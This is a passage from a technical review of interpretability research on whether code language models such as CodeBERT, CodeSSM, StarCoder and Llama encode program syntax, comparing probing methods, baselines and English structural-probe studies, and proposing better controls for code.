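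Later models have clearly surpassed the prediction. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Before translating it, the agents traced the control flow around every field of the program's data structures to establish how long each piece of memory had to remain available. Other agents reviewed the new code, and one noticed that a function would free memory that a delayed callback would still need. The code compiled without errors, so finding the fault required following the order of events.

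Bun's existing test suite passed on all six platforms before Sumner merged the new version. Sumner, who works for the model's maker, Anthropic, reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

The inference may still have been right about the behaviour of the models Anand and colleagues tested, which had at most 3.7 billion parameters. In *The Path Not Taken* (2026), models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored close to zero at predicting which parts of a program would run, while models with 20 to 30 billion did much better. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that accuracy at predicting a program's output generally fell as the number of branching decisions during its run increased, but Gemini 3 Pro's did not. The ability to follow program flow therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

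### A state space model and a matched transformer

The models in the 2024 study differ in size, training data and training tasks, so it is hard to say why one encodes more syntax than another. A more controlled comparison uses two models from *CodeSSM* (Verma, Anand and Mezini, 2025). Both were trained to fill in masked tokens on the same 1.8 million code samples, in pieces of 256 tokens.

RoCoder is a transformer similar to BERT. CodeSSM is a state space model, which has no attention heads. Each of its layers mixes information between tokens with two learned filters, one for each direction. Each filter weights the other tokens by how far away they are, regardless of what those tokens are.

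After fine-tuning, CodeSSM was slightly better than RoCoder at finding the best answer to a Stack Overflow question, with a mean reciprocal rank of 82.1 out of 100 against 80.9. It was worse at type inference (predicting the type of each token in a program), with an F1 of 0.624 against 0.687.

In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues used DirectProbe on the same three tasks to look for the reason. Before fine-tuning, CodeSSM encoded more syntax than RoCoder. The two were about equal on data flow in the early layers, but CodeSSM was well ahead in the deeper layers, and RoCoder's accuracy dropped in its final layers. CodeSSM's lead was larger on functions of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which were far longer than anything either model had seen in training.

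When fine-tuned for type inference, CodeSSM lost syntactic information, especially about tokens close together in the tree, while RoCoder gained information about such tokens. CodeSSM lost almost no syntactic information when fine-tuned for the Stack Overflow task.

Wu and colleagues trace the loss to CodeSSM's filters. During fine-tuning for type inference, the filters in the early layers shifted towards nearby tokens. The model lost short-range syntax even though this shift should have helped with it. They argue that two filters per layer are too few to capture both short-range and long-range relations.

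They tested this by training new versions of CodeSSM. Increasing the filters to eight in each direction raised the F1 for type inference from 59.2 to 61.2 out of 100, and the score for finding code from a description from 25.3 to 31.3. This supports the idea that the filters were a bottleneck. But they report no DirectProbe results for the new versions, so it isn't clear whether these kept more syntax during fine-tuning.

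This comparison is better evidence about architecture than the 2024 ones because the models match in size and training data, though it still involves only one model of each kind. RoCoder's improvement also counts against Anand and colleagues' earlier conclusion that fine-tuned models encode syntax worse. Their results vary by fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning CodeT5 to summarise code lowered its average distance accuracy in the last layer from 0.71 to 0.62 for pairs of a keyword and any token. CodeRL, a larger version of CodeT5 that learned to write programs from test results, scored 0.64, the same as the model it started from.

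## Syntax classifiers on small and large code models

Rebuilding a whole tree is a hard test because one misplaced split can make several constituents wrong. Training a classifier to predict a single property of a token, such as its label or its place in the tree, is easier. Researchers have trained such classifiers on models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Their results differ on which layers contain the most syntax, probably because a classifier can guess some properties from the token alone but needs context for others.

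### A token's place in the tree

Troshin and Chirkova trained linear probes on models with at most 400 million parameters, using 10,000 Java functions. In one task, the probe predicts the path from the root of the AST to a token, written as the number of the child to take at each step. The paths in `f(a) + b` are:

| Token | `f` | `(` | `a` | `)` | `+` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |

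The paths contain no labels, but together they determine the tree's shape and its root, which tree distances leave open.

The probe misclassified the paths of only 1.1% of tokens in the encoder of PLBART, an encoder-decoder model with 140 million parameters, and 1.3% in the encoder of CodeT5. However, the task covers only the 15 most frequent paths. In a Java function, the return type, the name and the opening bracket of the parameter list have nearly the same paths every time, whereas the path of a token in the body depends on how many statements come before it. Most of the 15 paths are therefore probably in the header and the first few statements, where a token's position in the text nearly determines its path.

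The baseline for this task always picks the most common path for each subtoken and ignores position. A probe could beat it by combining the token with its position, without using any syntactic information. A baseline that also used position would be much harder to beat.

In a second task, the probe predicts the depth of the whole AST from the average of the snippet's hidden states. Its predictions were off by 0.82 to 0.87 levels on average. Some of this error must come from the averaging. If *w* is the probe's weight vector, then, leaving aside a constant:

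```
w · (h_1 + ... + h_n) / n  =  (w · h_1 + ... + w · h_n) / n
```

The probe's prediction is an average of one score per token, but the depth of a tree is the maximum depth of its tokens. If every hidden state encoded its token's depth perfectly, the scores for `f(a) + b` would be 2, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1, which average 2.2, although the tree has depth 3. The probe can partly correct for this because deeper trees tend to have a higher average, but it can't pick out the deepest token.

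Layers 4 to 10 usually gave the best results on both tasks, much like the AST-Probe's middle-layer peaks. The English model BERT did worse than all the code models. RoBERTa was not tested, so the results don't show whether its good AST-Probe score came from code in its training data.

### Masking punctuation, keywords and names

Troshin and Chirkova also changed the input to find out which tokens the results depend on. They masked all punctuation, masked all keywords, or renamed the identifiers to `var1`, `var2` and so on. Masking punctuation lowered performance by far the most, bringing PLBART down to about BERT's level or below. The other two changes made little difference on the syntax tasks.

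This is to be expected from a model that parses well, because punctuation contains much of the information about the tree. Symbols such as `<` count as punctuation here, so masking turns `f(a) + b` into `f [MASK] a [MASK] [MASK] b`. The expression `f + a - -b` has a different tree but gives the same masked sequence, so no model could reliably tell the two apart without more context.

Keywords, by contrast, mostly affect labels, which neither syntax task includes. If a mask hides the first word of `while (x > 0) {`, the word could also be `if`, but each token's path would be the same either way. Renaming identifiers doesn't change the tree, so its small effect is more informative and suggests that the probes don't recover the tree's shape from familiar names.

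The comparison between punctuation and keywords is also confounded because code contains far more punctuation, so masking punctuation removes more of the input. In `f(a) + b`, half of the tokens are punctuation or operators and none are keywords. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the damage comes from the number of tokens masked alone.

### Shared subtrees and syntactic roles

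Ma and colleagues reject edge counts as a measure of syntax. They instead trained classifiers to predict whether two stretches of code belong to the same subtree, and to predict the syntactic role of a single token, using labels from tree-sitter for the roles.

They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. For a yes-or-no question it is:

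```
MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )
```

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. If the classifier correctly labels 48 of 50 related pairs and 48 of 50 unrelated pairs, the MCC is (48 · 48 − 2 · 2) / 2,500 = 0.92.

An earlier version of the study compared CodeBERT with a copy that had random weights throughout, including its embeddings:

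| Hidden states | Same subtree, Java | Same subtree, C/C++ | Role, Java | Role, C/C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random copy, best layer | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| CodeBERT, embeddings | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| CodeBERT, best layer | 0.92 (layer 2) | 0.93 (layer 2) | 0.84 (layer 9) | 0.90 (layer 10) |
| CodeBERT, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The random copy's score of 0.79 is high compared with the AST-Probe results, where random layers reached only half of CodeBERT's score. Here they reach about 85% of it on the subtree task, which suggests that much of the score comes from the classifier rather than from what the model learned in training.

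The classifier can certainly do that, because it receives the hidden states of every token in each stretch of code, combines them using learned weights (attention pooling), and passes the result through a multi-layer network. A linear probe can do none of this. Ma and colleagues also point out that identifying the tokens' positions is enough to solve the subtree task. For example, `a` and `(a)` overlap in the text, so they must lie on the same branch of the tree. Position vectors enter the model before the first layer, which would explain why the early layers do best.

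The results for roles are better evidence of learned syntax. CodeBERT's best layers beat the random copy by 0.19 MCC in Java and 0.24 in C and C++, but its embeddings do slightly worse than random ones. Token identity alone therefore gives an MCC of about 0.65, and the rest has to come from context that the trained layers add.

Rare roles may still be hard to recover. At the best layers, the F1 for roles was only about 0.40 in Java and 0.49 in C and C++, despite accuracies of 85% and 90%. The F1 is probably lower because it weights every role equally, so a role that appears a few times counts as much as one that appears thousands of times.

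### Model size and reading direction

In the 2024 revision, Ma and colleagues extended the tests to seven models. They class three of these as large language models: StarCoder (15 billion parameters), CodeLlama-7b, and CodeT5+ (770 million). On the subtree task, these three did best in layers 4 and 5 and had at most a minimal advantage over CodeBERT and the other small models. The small models did better on the role task.

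CodeT5 was the best of the small models at role classification in most of the middle layers, although it had scored below CodeBERT on the AST-Probe. The tasks differ, but the reversal is consistent with the suspicion that the AST-Probe's orthogonal constraint puts CodeT5 at a disadvantage.

Ma and colleagues suggest that syntax is harder to find in the larger models' hidden states because they contain so much other information, but stress that a low score doesn't show that syntactic information is missing. These hidden states have 4,096 numbers per token in CodeLlama and 6,144 in StarCoder. A classifier with eight times as many inputs also needs more training data to avoid overfitting.

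A simpler explanation for StarCoder and CodeLlama is that a token in a GPT-style model can't attend to later ones. The model processes the `f` in `f(a) + b` without seeing the bracket after it, so `f` could just as well be a variable, as in `f + a`. However large the model is, the hidden state of `f` can contain only a guess about what comes next. This affects the subtree task less, because the hidden states of the later stretch of code can contain information about both stretches. The explanation matches the results, where the large models fell behind on roles but not on subtrees.

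However, it can't be the whole explanation, because CodeT5+ has an encoder that reads in both directions and also showed no clear advantage. Giving a GPT-style model the same snippet twice and probing only the second copy would help separate the two effects, because every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy.

Troshin and Chirkova provide some further evidence on reading direction. In CodeT5, the probe's error rate for paths was 3.6% on the decoder, which processes tokens from left to right, and 1.3% on the encoder. In PLBART the two were almost equal, at 1.2% and 1.1%. These decoders also receive the encoder's output, so unlike StarCoder, they aren't limited to earlier tokens. CodeGPT2 does have that limit, but it still beat BERT on both syntax tasks, which suggests that training on code matters more here than reading in both directions.

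Their study also includes two pairs of models that differ mainly in size:

| Task (lower is better) | PLBART, 140M | PLBART, 400M | CodeT5, 60M | CodeT5, 220M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token path, error | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Tree depth, mean error in levels | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Whether a variable is declared, error | 4.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The larger models are no better at syntax, but they are much better at detecting undeclared variables, which requires tracking where each name is valid. Error rates on the path task are near 1%, so a larger model has almost no room to improve.

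The evidence that size doesn't help is therefore weak. The matched pairs are small, and one of their two syntax tasks is too easy. The larger models in Ma and colleagues' study differ from the small ones in architecture and training data as well as size. Running a harder syntax task on several sizes of one current model would be far more informative.

### Node types in Llama and Qwen

Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tested two GPT-style models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the type of AST node a token belongs to, such as a function definition or a binary operation. The code came from HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems with solutions in languages including C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript.

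In both models, accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around layer 9 of Llama's 32 and layer 36 of Qwen's 64, and then recovered. The paper presents the accuracies only as curves and describes no baseline for this probe.

The obvious baseline would be a lookup table that gives each token its most common node type. A plus sign nearly always belongs to a binary operation and `def` to a function definition, so the table could be very accurate. If classifiers trained on the earliest layers did no better than the table, their high accuracy would show only that those layers still encode the token's identity, not that they have processed any syntax.

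The dip is also consistent with the models retaining the token's identity. Both models use the GPT-2 order of normalisation, so the residual stream is a plain sum that still includes the original embedding at layer 9 or 36. But later layers add other vectors to the stream, which can make the embedding harder for a linear classifier to separate.

Yin and colleagues argue that in these layers the models represent what a program does instead of how it is written. Their main evidence is that two versions of a function have especially similar average hidden states in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen. This holds whether the versions differ only in variable names or are in different programming languages. This alone would be weak evidence, because unrelated functions might also have similar average hidden states in those layers.

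A test on clones, pairs of programs that do the same thing, deals with this objection. The method labels two programs as clones if their average hidden states are similar enough, so it fails if unrelated programs also have similar states. It worked best at layer 9 of Llama, where node types were hardest to read, so the dip in syntax coincides with a gain in other information. The F1 at that layer was 0.82, compared with 0.68 from asking the model directly whether the programs were equivalent. For Qwen, the best layer was 38, with an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.77 from asking directly.

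They attribute the recovery in the last layers to the need to produce valid code. This is plausible, since a model that has just processed a `+` must predict an operand next, and that requirement depends on the type of the current node. Ma and colleagues also found that scores on the subtree task rose sharply in the last layer of StarCoder and CodeLlama but dropped in CodeBERT's. CodeBERT's last layer fills in masked tokens, so it needs less information about what comes next.

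### Clusters found without labels

A classifier trained on AST labels may pick up distinctions that play only a minor part in how the hidden states are arranged. To avoid this, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, grouped the hidden states before looking at the labels. They used k-means, which divides vectors into a chosen number of clusters, in this case 350, so that each vector is close to its cluster's centre.

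A cluster matches an AST label if at least 90% of its tokens have that label. The table shows how many of the 350 clusters in each model's last layer matched a label and, in brackets, how many of the 72 labels they covered.

| Model | Original model | Fine-tuned to predict AST labels | Fine-tuned to detect compile errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 328 (36) | 341 (55) | 306 (25) |
| UniXcoder | 96 (5) | 343 (48) | 248 (20) |
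| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 274 (20) | | |

In CodeBERT, 94% of the clusters match a label, but they cover only half of the labels, so many clusters must share a label. A lot of these are probably groups of identifiers. One cluster contains variable names such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. It counts as syntactic if all of these have the label for identifiers, even though their spelling distinguishes it from other clusters. In about a third of CodeBERT's clusters, most tokens share a prefix, and in a similar proportion, most share a suffix.

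The clusters were not compared with random ones. If nearly all the tokens were identifiers, any grouping would match. UniXcoder's 96 clusters suggest that this isn't the case, since any grouping would then have matched there too.

Sharma and colleagues also removed the most frequent tokens, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because they formed large, uninformative clusters. This makes sense for finding interesting groups, but it excludes much of the punctuation that the tree's shape depends on. Their results concern categories of token and provide little evidence about nesting.

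The match was closest in the early and middle layers, then declined gradually in CodeBERT and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and sharply in UniXcoder. Ma and colleagues found that UniXcoder falls behind the other small models after layer 7, and DirectProbe's accuracy for it was much lower in the last layer than at layer 5. Three quite different methods therefore suggest that UniXcoder's later layers represent syntax less well. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's count of 274 clusters is probably also lower than its best layer would give, so it isn't evidence that the larger model represents syntax less well than CodeBERT.

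Fine-tuning UniXcoder to predict AST labels raised the number of matching clusters in its last layer from 96 to 343, and even fine-tuning it to detect compile errors raised the number to 248. In CodeBERT, the compile-error task lowered the number slightly. UniXcoder's last layer seems to be specialised for its original training, and almost any new task may restore syntactic information that the earlier layers still contain.

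Troshin and Chirkova measured how fine-tuning PLBART affected its probe results on all eight of their tasks, most of which don't concern syntax. Fine-tuning it to translate Python into Java left the results almost unchanged, and fine-tuning it to write or summarise code lowered them slightly. The results fell most when it was fine-tuned to detect defects or clones. They suggest that these last two models rely on spurious features, but answering yes or no may also not require a model to keep most details of the code, even if the features it uses are sound. When they trained the same architecture from random weights on the fine-tuning tasks, the probe results were usually much worse and sometimes close to the baselines, so most of the information must come from pretraining.

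### Why the best layers differ

The studies appear to contradict one another about where syntax is easiest to find:

| Study | Property | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Type of the token's AST node | Earliest |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether two stretches of code share a subtree | Early (layer 2 of CodeBERT) |
| Sharma and colleagues | Clusters that match AST labels | Early and middle |
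| Troshin and Chirkova | Path from the root, depth of the tree | Middle (4 to 10) |
| Ma and colleagues | Syntactic role of a token | Deep (layers 9 and 10 of CodeBERT) |

Most of the differences can be explained by how much context each property requires. A classifier can often guess the node type from the token alone, and the early layers identify the token most clearly. To find a token's path from the root, the model has to combine information from earlier tokens, which takes several layers of attention. Whether two stretches of code share a subtree also depends on context, but the classifier can combine that information itself if the hidden states contain the tokens' positions.

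This explanation fits syntactic roles less well, because a role is also a kind of label, yet the deep layers do best on roles. One reason may be that the labels differ. The token is usually enough to predict the label if every variable counts as the same type of node, but not if the label distinguishes a function's name from its parameters. The models also differ. CodeBERT's deeper layers can use tokens on both sides, while Llama and Qwen can't use later tokens at any layer, and those are often the ones needed to determine the label.

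One could test this explanation by comparing tokens whose label varies with tokens whose label is nearly fixed. An opening bracket belongs to an argument list in `f(a)` but to a parenthesised expression in `(a + b) * c`, whereas `def` nearly always has the same label. If the explanation is right, accuracy on opening brackets should peak in later layers than accuracy on `def` within a single model. If both peaked in the earliest layers, the amount of context could not be the reason, and differences between the models or the classifiers would be a more likely cause.

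## What tests on English show about structural probes

A probe can also predict syntax from nearby words and from the identity of the words themselves. Researchers who study English, who invented the structural probe, have tested for these shortcuts much more thoroughly than researchers who study code.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own by training it on meaningless labels. The main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

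The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity, the measure that TypeProbe later used. The table shows it for three probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is the most accurate on real tags, but only by 0.1 points, and it can memorise almost any set of tags. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

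Hewitt and Liang also built a control for the task of finding each word's parent in a syntax tree. They randomly assigned each distinct word a rule that made its parent either itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real parents and 93.0% on the random rules. A simpler probe, which compares two words through a single matrix, scored 89.0% on the real parents and 82.4% on the random rules.

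Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe memorised the real task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the random task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same random tag, so a probe that only memorises does best on that task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags. It ranked worst in the comparison on selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

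*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to control tasks that doesn't need random labels. It measures how compactly one can encode the real labels given the hidden states, so a probe that needs a lot of capacity or data gets a worse score. Researchers still use control tasks, though. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as leaving open whether the probe used the intended information.

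### What a random-weight baseline misses

A random-weight baseline can understate what training added. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through a random layer and used the same linear probe on the result:

| Vectors | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

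Layer 2 beats the random layer by only 0.3 points on real tags, but this gap probably understates what training added. The probe's score on random tags shows that it is much worse at recognising individual words in layer 2. To reach nearly the same accuracy on real tags, it must rely more on something else, probably a representation of the part of speech.

Comparing a model with a random-weights baseline can also overstate how much syntax the model encodes. Some of the improvement over the baseline could come from nearby tokens alone, as could some of CodeBERT's gain on the AST-Probe.

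Vigneaux and colleagues tried a different control, a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words in random order. It could learn which words occur together, but not how English arranges them. The best probe recovered 9.3% of the correct links, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base, so word co-occurrence alone can't explain BERT's score. However, 9.3% is far below the 48.9% that Hewitt and Manning got by linking each word to the next. The shuffled model's vectors apparently don't show clearly which words are neighbours, so this control can't separate syntax from simple word order.

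### Distance, depth and misleading nouns

In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained probes on ordinary web text and tested them on 80,000 artificial sentences that varied one factor at a time. They used layer 16 of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and checked whether each probe linked a verb to its subject.

| Factor | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | "The mouse quickly and silently moves" | Accuracy was 0.4 lower by a distance of three words |
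| Depth | "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves" | Accuracy on the innermost pair ("fox" and "protects") fell as the nesting got deeper |
| Misleading noun | "The mouse by the cat moves" | Wrong trees outnumbered correct ones |

In the last example, the probe tends to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". It made more errors when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. Errors on these sentences were somewhat less common with BERT-large, which uses context from both directions.

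Depth mattered in ordinary text too. At a depth of 10, the trained probe did about as well as the raw distances between hidden states. The predictability of the words made little difference.

The probes still did far better than a baseline that uses only the distance between words, but they depend heavily on that distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most links in the training text join neighbouring words. The models may also represent long links less well, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

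Vigneaux and colleagues found the same decline with distance in five models. In BERT-base, they trained a probe after every attention and feed-forward step, instead of one per layer. The probe directly after the eighth layer's attention step did best. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, peaked at 78.3%, lower than the much smaller BERT-base.

They also scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately. For BERT-base, three properties of a relation explain 74% of the variation in these scores:

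- **Average distance**, on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the distance lowers the score by about 17 points.
- **Spread of the distances.** For a given average, relations with more varied distances score higher, because more of their links are short.
- **Diversity of the governing words**, such as the verbs that take an object. The more these words differ in meaning, the lower the score.

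Vigneaux and colleagues see the effect of diversity as a limit on abstraction. If a model represented "object of" the same way for every verb, the variety of verbs shouldn't matter. The probe may also be partly responsible, since it has to fit all these words with one matrix.

### Reading the type of a link from its direction

The structural probe can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", because both sentences have the same links. In 2024, Diego-Simón and colleagues introduced the Polar Probe to address this. It works like the structural probe, with its own matrix *B*, but it also predicts the type of a link from the direction of the transformed difference between two words' vectors.

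Training adds a second term to the structural probe's loss. For two links with differences *s* and *s′*, it is:

```
( cos(Bs, Bs′) − same )²
```

Here *same* is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Training therefore makes "chases" minus "cat" point the same way as other verb-subject differences, and makes it perpendicular to "chases" minus "mouse", which is a verb-object difference.

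For a new link between two words, the probe picks the type whose average direction has the largest absolute cosine with the link's direction. The sign of that cosine shows which word governs the other.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the directions by measuring how often two links of the same type are better aligned than two links of different types. Guessing would score 50%.

| Vectors | Score |
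|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95% |
| Raw hidden states | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar Probe on a model with random weights | 50% |

The Polar Probe found as many links as the structural probe. In Llama-2-7B, its score for links with the correct type and direction was about 90% higher in relative terms. The structural probe was not trained on link types, so some advantage was to be expected.

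The 80% for raw hidden states probably comes from word classes, since verbs tend to have similar vectors and so do nouns. A model with random weights throughout doesn't group words this way. The 50% baseline therefore doesn't show how much the Polar Probe gains from word classes alone. The AST-Probe's random baseline is fairer in this respect because it keeps CodeBERT's trained embeddings.

The AST-Probe also reads labels from the direction of a difference, but it applies the idea to a different kind of tree:

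| | Polar Probe | AST-Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs it labels | Any two linked words | Neighbouring tokens only |
| Length of the difference | Number of edges between the words | Order in which to split the tree |
| Direction of the difference | Type of link between the words | Label of the lowest node that contains both tokens |
| Matrix | Any linear map | Nearly orthonormal rows |

The English results therefore support using directions for labels, but not the AST-Probe's assumption that two neighbouring tokens contain enough information about a large constituent.

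The Polar Probe's score peaked at about 128 dimensions, within the range that Hernández López and colleagues found for code. Unlike the AST-Probe, the Polar Probe has no orthogonal constraint, so its matrix can shrink unhelpful directions. Because its score still peaked, it is somewhat less likely that the constraint alone explains why the AST-Probe did worse in larger subspaces.

### How trees form across layers

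In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) asked whether BERT builds small phrases before it connects them into a sentence. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small phrases are "the concert" and "a major stir". The larger structure links "caused" to "concert" and "stir".

They trained a structural probe at each layer, on a weighted average of that layer and all earlier ones. For each part of the tree, they calculated an *expected layer*, the average of the layers at which the score improves, weighted by the size of each improvement. If a score rises by 0.2 at layer 2 and by 0.1 at layer 5, the expected layer is (0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.3 = 3.

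In both sizes of BERT, small phrases had lower expected layers than the links to the main verb, which suggests that the trees form from the bottom up. In GPT-2, the small phrases and the links to the main verb formed at about the same depth.

Distance may explain part of this pattern, because links to the main verb tend to be longer. In the example, "caused" is three words from "stir", while no link inside the small phrases is longer than two. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of BERT are better at long links in general. Comparing links inside small phrases with main-verb links of the same length would separate the effect of distance from the effect of link type.

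Someya and colleagues also tested whether BERT preferred the correct verb form in sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base tended to fail when it formed the main-verb links in unusually early layers, and BERT-large when it formed them in late layers. Someya and colleagues conclude that there is a best stage for connecting the parts of a sentence, but each model failed on fewer than 20 of the 1,000 sentences.

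The method relies on distances between words and may not suit trees with non-leaf nodes. For code, one could instead train the AST-Probe at every layer and calculate the expected layer separately for short and long constituents.

### Predicting hidden states from syntax

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of a hidden state is about syntax. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of probing and predicted the hidden states from known features of the text. Their encoding probe is a linear regression, scored by the share of variance it fails to explain. In an invented example, if removing the syntactic features raises that share from 0.60 to 0.63, those features explain a 0.03 share of the variance that the other features can't.

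In BERT-base, removing either the word features or the syntactic features increased the error, though removing the word features increased it more. Syntax therefore contributes something beyond word identity. However, the syntactic features included each word's position in the sentence and the number of words. BERT adds a position vector to every token, so some of the apparent contribution of syntax could come from position.

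In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from the top layers, although these sounds explained almost none of the variance there. Syntax in code models could be similar. A 128-dimensional subspace has a sixth of CodeBERT's 768 dimensions, but it could account for much more or less than a sixth of the variance. An encoding probe with separate features for tokens, positions and the AST would measure how much the AST explains beyond the other two.

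### Short constituents and delimiters in code

Short links also dominate the scores for code, since a typical function has many small constituents and few large ones. Suppose a function has 40 constituents and 30 of them cover at most five tokens. A probe that finds those 30 and returns ten wrong spans for the rest has an F1 of 0.75, the same as CodeBERT's score in Python, and could do so without finding any loops or blocks.

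The longest links also span more tokens in code than in English. In the CodeSyntax benchmark by Shen and colleagues, 12 types of relation in code averaged more than 10 tokens, while none in their English data did. Even when each method had 20 guesses, simple rules found 96.3% of the Python relations, while attention heads in the best model found 91.4%.

Brackets, commas, colons and indentation also mark much of a program's tree explicitly, which English rarely does. In `f(a) + b`, pairing the brackets gives the constituent `(a)`, and adding the name directly before them gives `f(a)`. The only other constituent is the whole expression. Shen and colleagues found that including newlines and semicolons noticeably affected their results, and in Troshin and Chirkova's tests, masking punctuation worsened results the most.

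A high score could therefore mean only that the model tracks brackets. The main code studies used these baselines:

| Study | Tokens alone | Random weights | Position or fixed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, tree distances | Yes | No | No |
| Wan and colleagues, tree induction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hernández López and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
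| Troshin and Chirkova, token paths | Yes | Only after fine-tuning | No |
| Anand and colleagues, DirectProbe | No | No | No |
| Shen and colleagues, attention | Keywords | No | Yes |

None of these studies reports a control task with random labels. Gorgone and Carcassi used one, but for types instead of syntax.

### A suitable control for code

A better baseline would give the AST-Probe only delimiters and positions. One way is to train a small copy of CodeBERT on code in which a single placeholder stands for every name, number, keyword and operator:

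| Original | `f` | `(` | `a` | `)` | `+` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline input | `_` | `(` | `_` | `)` | `_` | `_` |

The copy could learn to match brackets and count tokens, and its hidden states would contain context, which the AST-Probe needs because it reads only two tokens at a time. If the copy scored 0.65 in Python, it would be nearly three quarters of the way from the random layers (0.371) to CodeBERT (0.751), so most of CodeBERT's gain over the random layers could come from delimiters and position. The comparison should also include a score without labels, since the copy can't distinguish `if` from `while`.

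Random labels could separately test whether a probe relies on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states help a model when researchers copy them into another run. Early states help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position alone. As one control, the researchers shuffled the correct labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

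For code, one could shuffle labels between different functions, among gaps at the same position. The first gap in a Python function nearly always has the same label, so shuffling would hardly change it. The AST-Probe would then get almost no credit for predicting it.

Artificial code could also do the job of the artificial English sentences. Take these two expressions:

```
a + f(x, y) * c
a * f(x, y) + c
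```

In `a + f(x) * c` and `a * f(x) + c`, the delimiters are in the same places, but the call belongs with `c` in the first and with `a` in the second, so a delimiter baseline can't distinguish them. Adding arguments to the call moves the two operators further apart, just as adverbs between "mouse" and "moves" separate the subject from its verb. Putting an operator inside the brackets, as in `a + f(x * y) * c`, adds a distraction similar to the misleading noun in the English tests.

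If the AST-Probe still grouped the call correctly as the argument list grew, the hidden states would have to contain structure that delimiters and nearby tokens don't supply. If its accuracy dropped as quickly as accuracy did for English verbs and subjects, its overall F1 would mostly reflect performance on short constituents.

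## Whether models use the syntax that probes find

A probe can recover a syntax tree from CodeBERT's hidden states even if CodeBERT doesn't use the tree to predict code, because the probe's score doesn't depend on what the later layers do with those states. To test whether CodeBERT uses the tree, an experimenter has to change something inside the model, run the remaining layers and see whether the predictions change.

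To test whether a model uses the syntax that a probe finds, researchers can erase the subspace the probe found, swap its contents between two inputs, or switch off attention heads. No study seems to have erased or swapped an AST subspace in a code model. The evidence on code comes mostly from work on attention heads.

### Erasing a subspace

Erasure removes the part of each hidden state that lies in the syntactic subspace *S*:

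```
h  ←  h − P_S(h)
```

If *S* consisted of the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, the hidden state (4, 1, 7) would become (0, 0, 7).

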